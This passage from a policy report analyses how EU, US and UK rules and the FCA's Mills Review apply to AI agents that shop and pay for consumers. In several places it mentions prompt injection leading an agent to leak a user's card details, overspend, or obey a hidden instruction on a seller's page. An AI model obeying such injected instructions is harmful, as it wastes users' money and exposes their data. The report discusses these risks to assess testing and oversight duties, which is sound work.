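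Product liability law is less useful. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, in products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that a defect in the product caused the damage. But the Directive covers only injury, harm to property and loss of data, not purely financial loss, so the ticket buyer could not use it. American courts generally apply a similar restriction.

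The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by their purpose. Its strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess whether an individual is likely to repay a loan, but not systems that shop, make payments or trade. An AI agent marketed for choosing borrowers would need testing, automatic logs, a way for a person to stop it and protection against attempts to manipulate it. These duties would fill most of the empty cells in the table, but none would apply to the same company's shopping assistant. Under an amendment that European negotiators agreed on in May 2026, the duties apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026.

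Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them by simulating attacks. Those tests are meant to find large-scale risks, so a model that sometimes pays $1,900 for $400 tickets could still pass.

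European data protection law also requires companies to test regularly whether their security protects personal data. A provider should therefore check whether a prompt injection can make its AI agent reveal a user's address or card number, whatever the provider's financial category. This law does not require a similar test of whether the injection can make the agent spend the user's money.

Two other sets of rules apply only to licensed firms or banks. Since January 17, 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required payment institutions, investment firms and other financial firms to manage their technology risks, report major incidents and control their suppliers. All but the smallest must run yearly tests of the systems that support their important functions. If a payment institution relies on an AI agent for such a function, it should test the agent too, but the act does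 not require it to test whether the agent follows users' instructions. The act affects an unlicensed AI company mainly through the company's contracts with licensed customers. European regulators can also directly supervise technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system.

In 2011, US bank regulators told banks to check independently that their models worked as intended. They replaced that guidance in April 2026 and excluded generative AI and AI agents from the new version. A bank's general duty to operate safely still means it cannot ignore the risks, but the most detailed American advice on testing models no longer covers the models that AI agents use. That advice never applied to software companies that supplied consumers directly.

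### What the Mills Review found

The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July as *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), concludes that the current framework is sound but predicts more strain as people hand more decisions to AI. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the first, a person uses AI as a tool. At the second, the two work together, and at the third, the AI recommends and the person decides. At the fourth, the AI prepares an action for the person to approve, as ChatGPT Wallet does now. At the fifth, the AI acts within set limits while the person monitors the results, as in the ticket example.

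| British rules | Level at which they first become harder to apply | Expected problem at level five |
|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience | One | A failure could spread quickly across firms |
| Regulatory perimeter | Two | It may miss companies with great influence over consumers |
| Boundary between financial advice and guidance | Three | AI agents may manage people's finances without the rules on advice |
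| Senior managers' personal accountability | Four | Managers may struggle to show meaningful control |
| Consumer Duty | Four | Firms may struggle to show consent and good outcomes |

The Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers work fairly well until AI starts preparing or taking actions. The perimeter, which determines who needs a license, comes under strain earlier, when AI only influences a choice. The rules on how licensed firms behave may therefore last longer than the rules on who needs a license. Operational resilience is different because its problem is mainly shared suppliers. An outage at one AI company could affect many banks, even if they used its model only as a tool.

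The ratings are judgments about the future, informed by 140 written submissions, meetings and consumer research. They do not show that any of these rules has already failed. Mills had not seen technology companies try to make financial services a core business, which makes the warnings about the perimeter less urgent. But consumers already use general-purpose chatbots for decisions about savings, pensions and debt.

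Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose AI models outside the perimeter and finish within three to six months, which would mean by January 2027. The FCA would examine how people use these models to manage money, what harm could result and whether unlicensed companies gain an unfair advantage. It could then change its guidance, leave the perimeter where it is or ask the government to move it.

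Mills suggested that the FCA seek new powers in the longer term, including some under the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury regulate a specific activity without requiring every company that carries it on to obtain full authorization. This regime could help with the main weakness in the table of duties. For example, the Treasury could designate the placing of payments by AI agents, and the rules could then require every provider to test spending limits and keep an emergency stop. These duties would not depend on who controls the money, so a provider could not avoid them by giving up control. Mills did not propose these rules, and they would probably need careful drafting to exclude ordinary software such as browsers.

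### The planned framework for AI agents

Mills also recommended that the FCA develop a trusted protocol for AI agents in finance. It would link each agent to a consumer and replace approval of each payment with limited permissions that the consumer can withdraw. Records would show what authority the agent had and what it did. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Mills treats this kind of finance as a significant development by 2030 and beyond.

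The FCA is already planning a framework for agentic finance. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, discussed the plan in an October speech at a Bloomberg event, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the framework will cover an AI agent's identity, its delegated authority, accountability and the execution of transactions.

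A standard way to express delegated authority could let a bank check the ticket buyer's $400 limit before paying, and rules on accountability could determine who owes the extra $1,500. The four subjects do not include testing, though an agent with a verified identity and valid permission to spend $400 could still buy bad seats for $395 or obey a hidden instruction on a seller's page.

It is also unclear how binding the framework will be. The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI and prefers to rely on its existing rules, so it may publish guidance or support an industry standard. It could not impose either on a provider outside its regulatory perimeter, but banks could enforce a standard in practice by refusing payments from AI agents that do not meet it.
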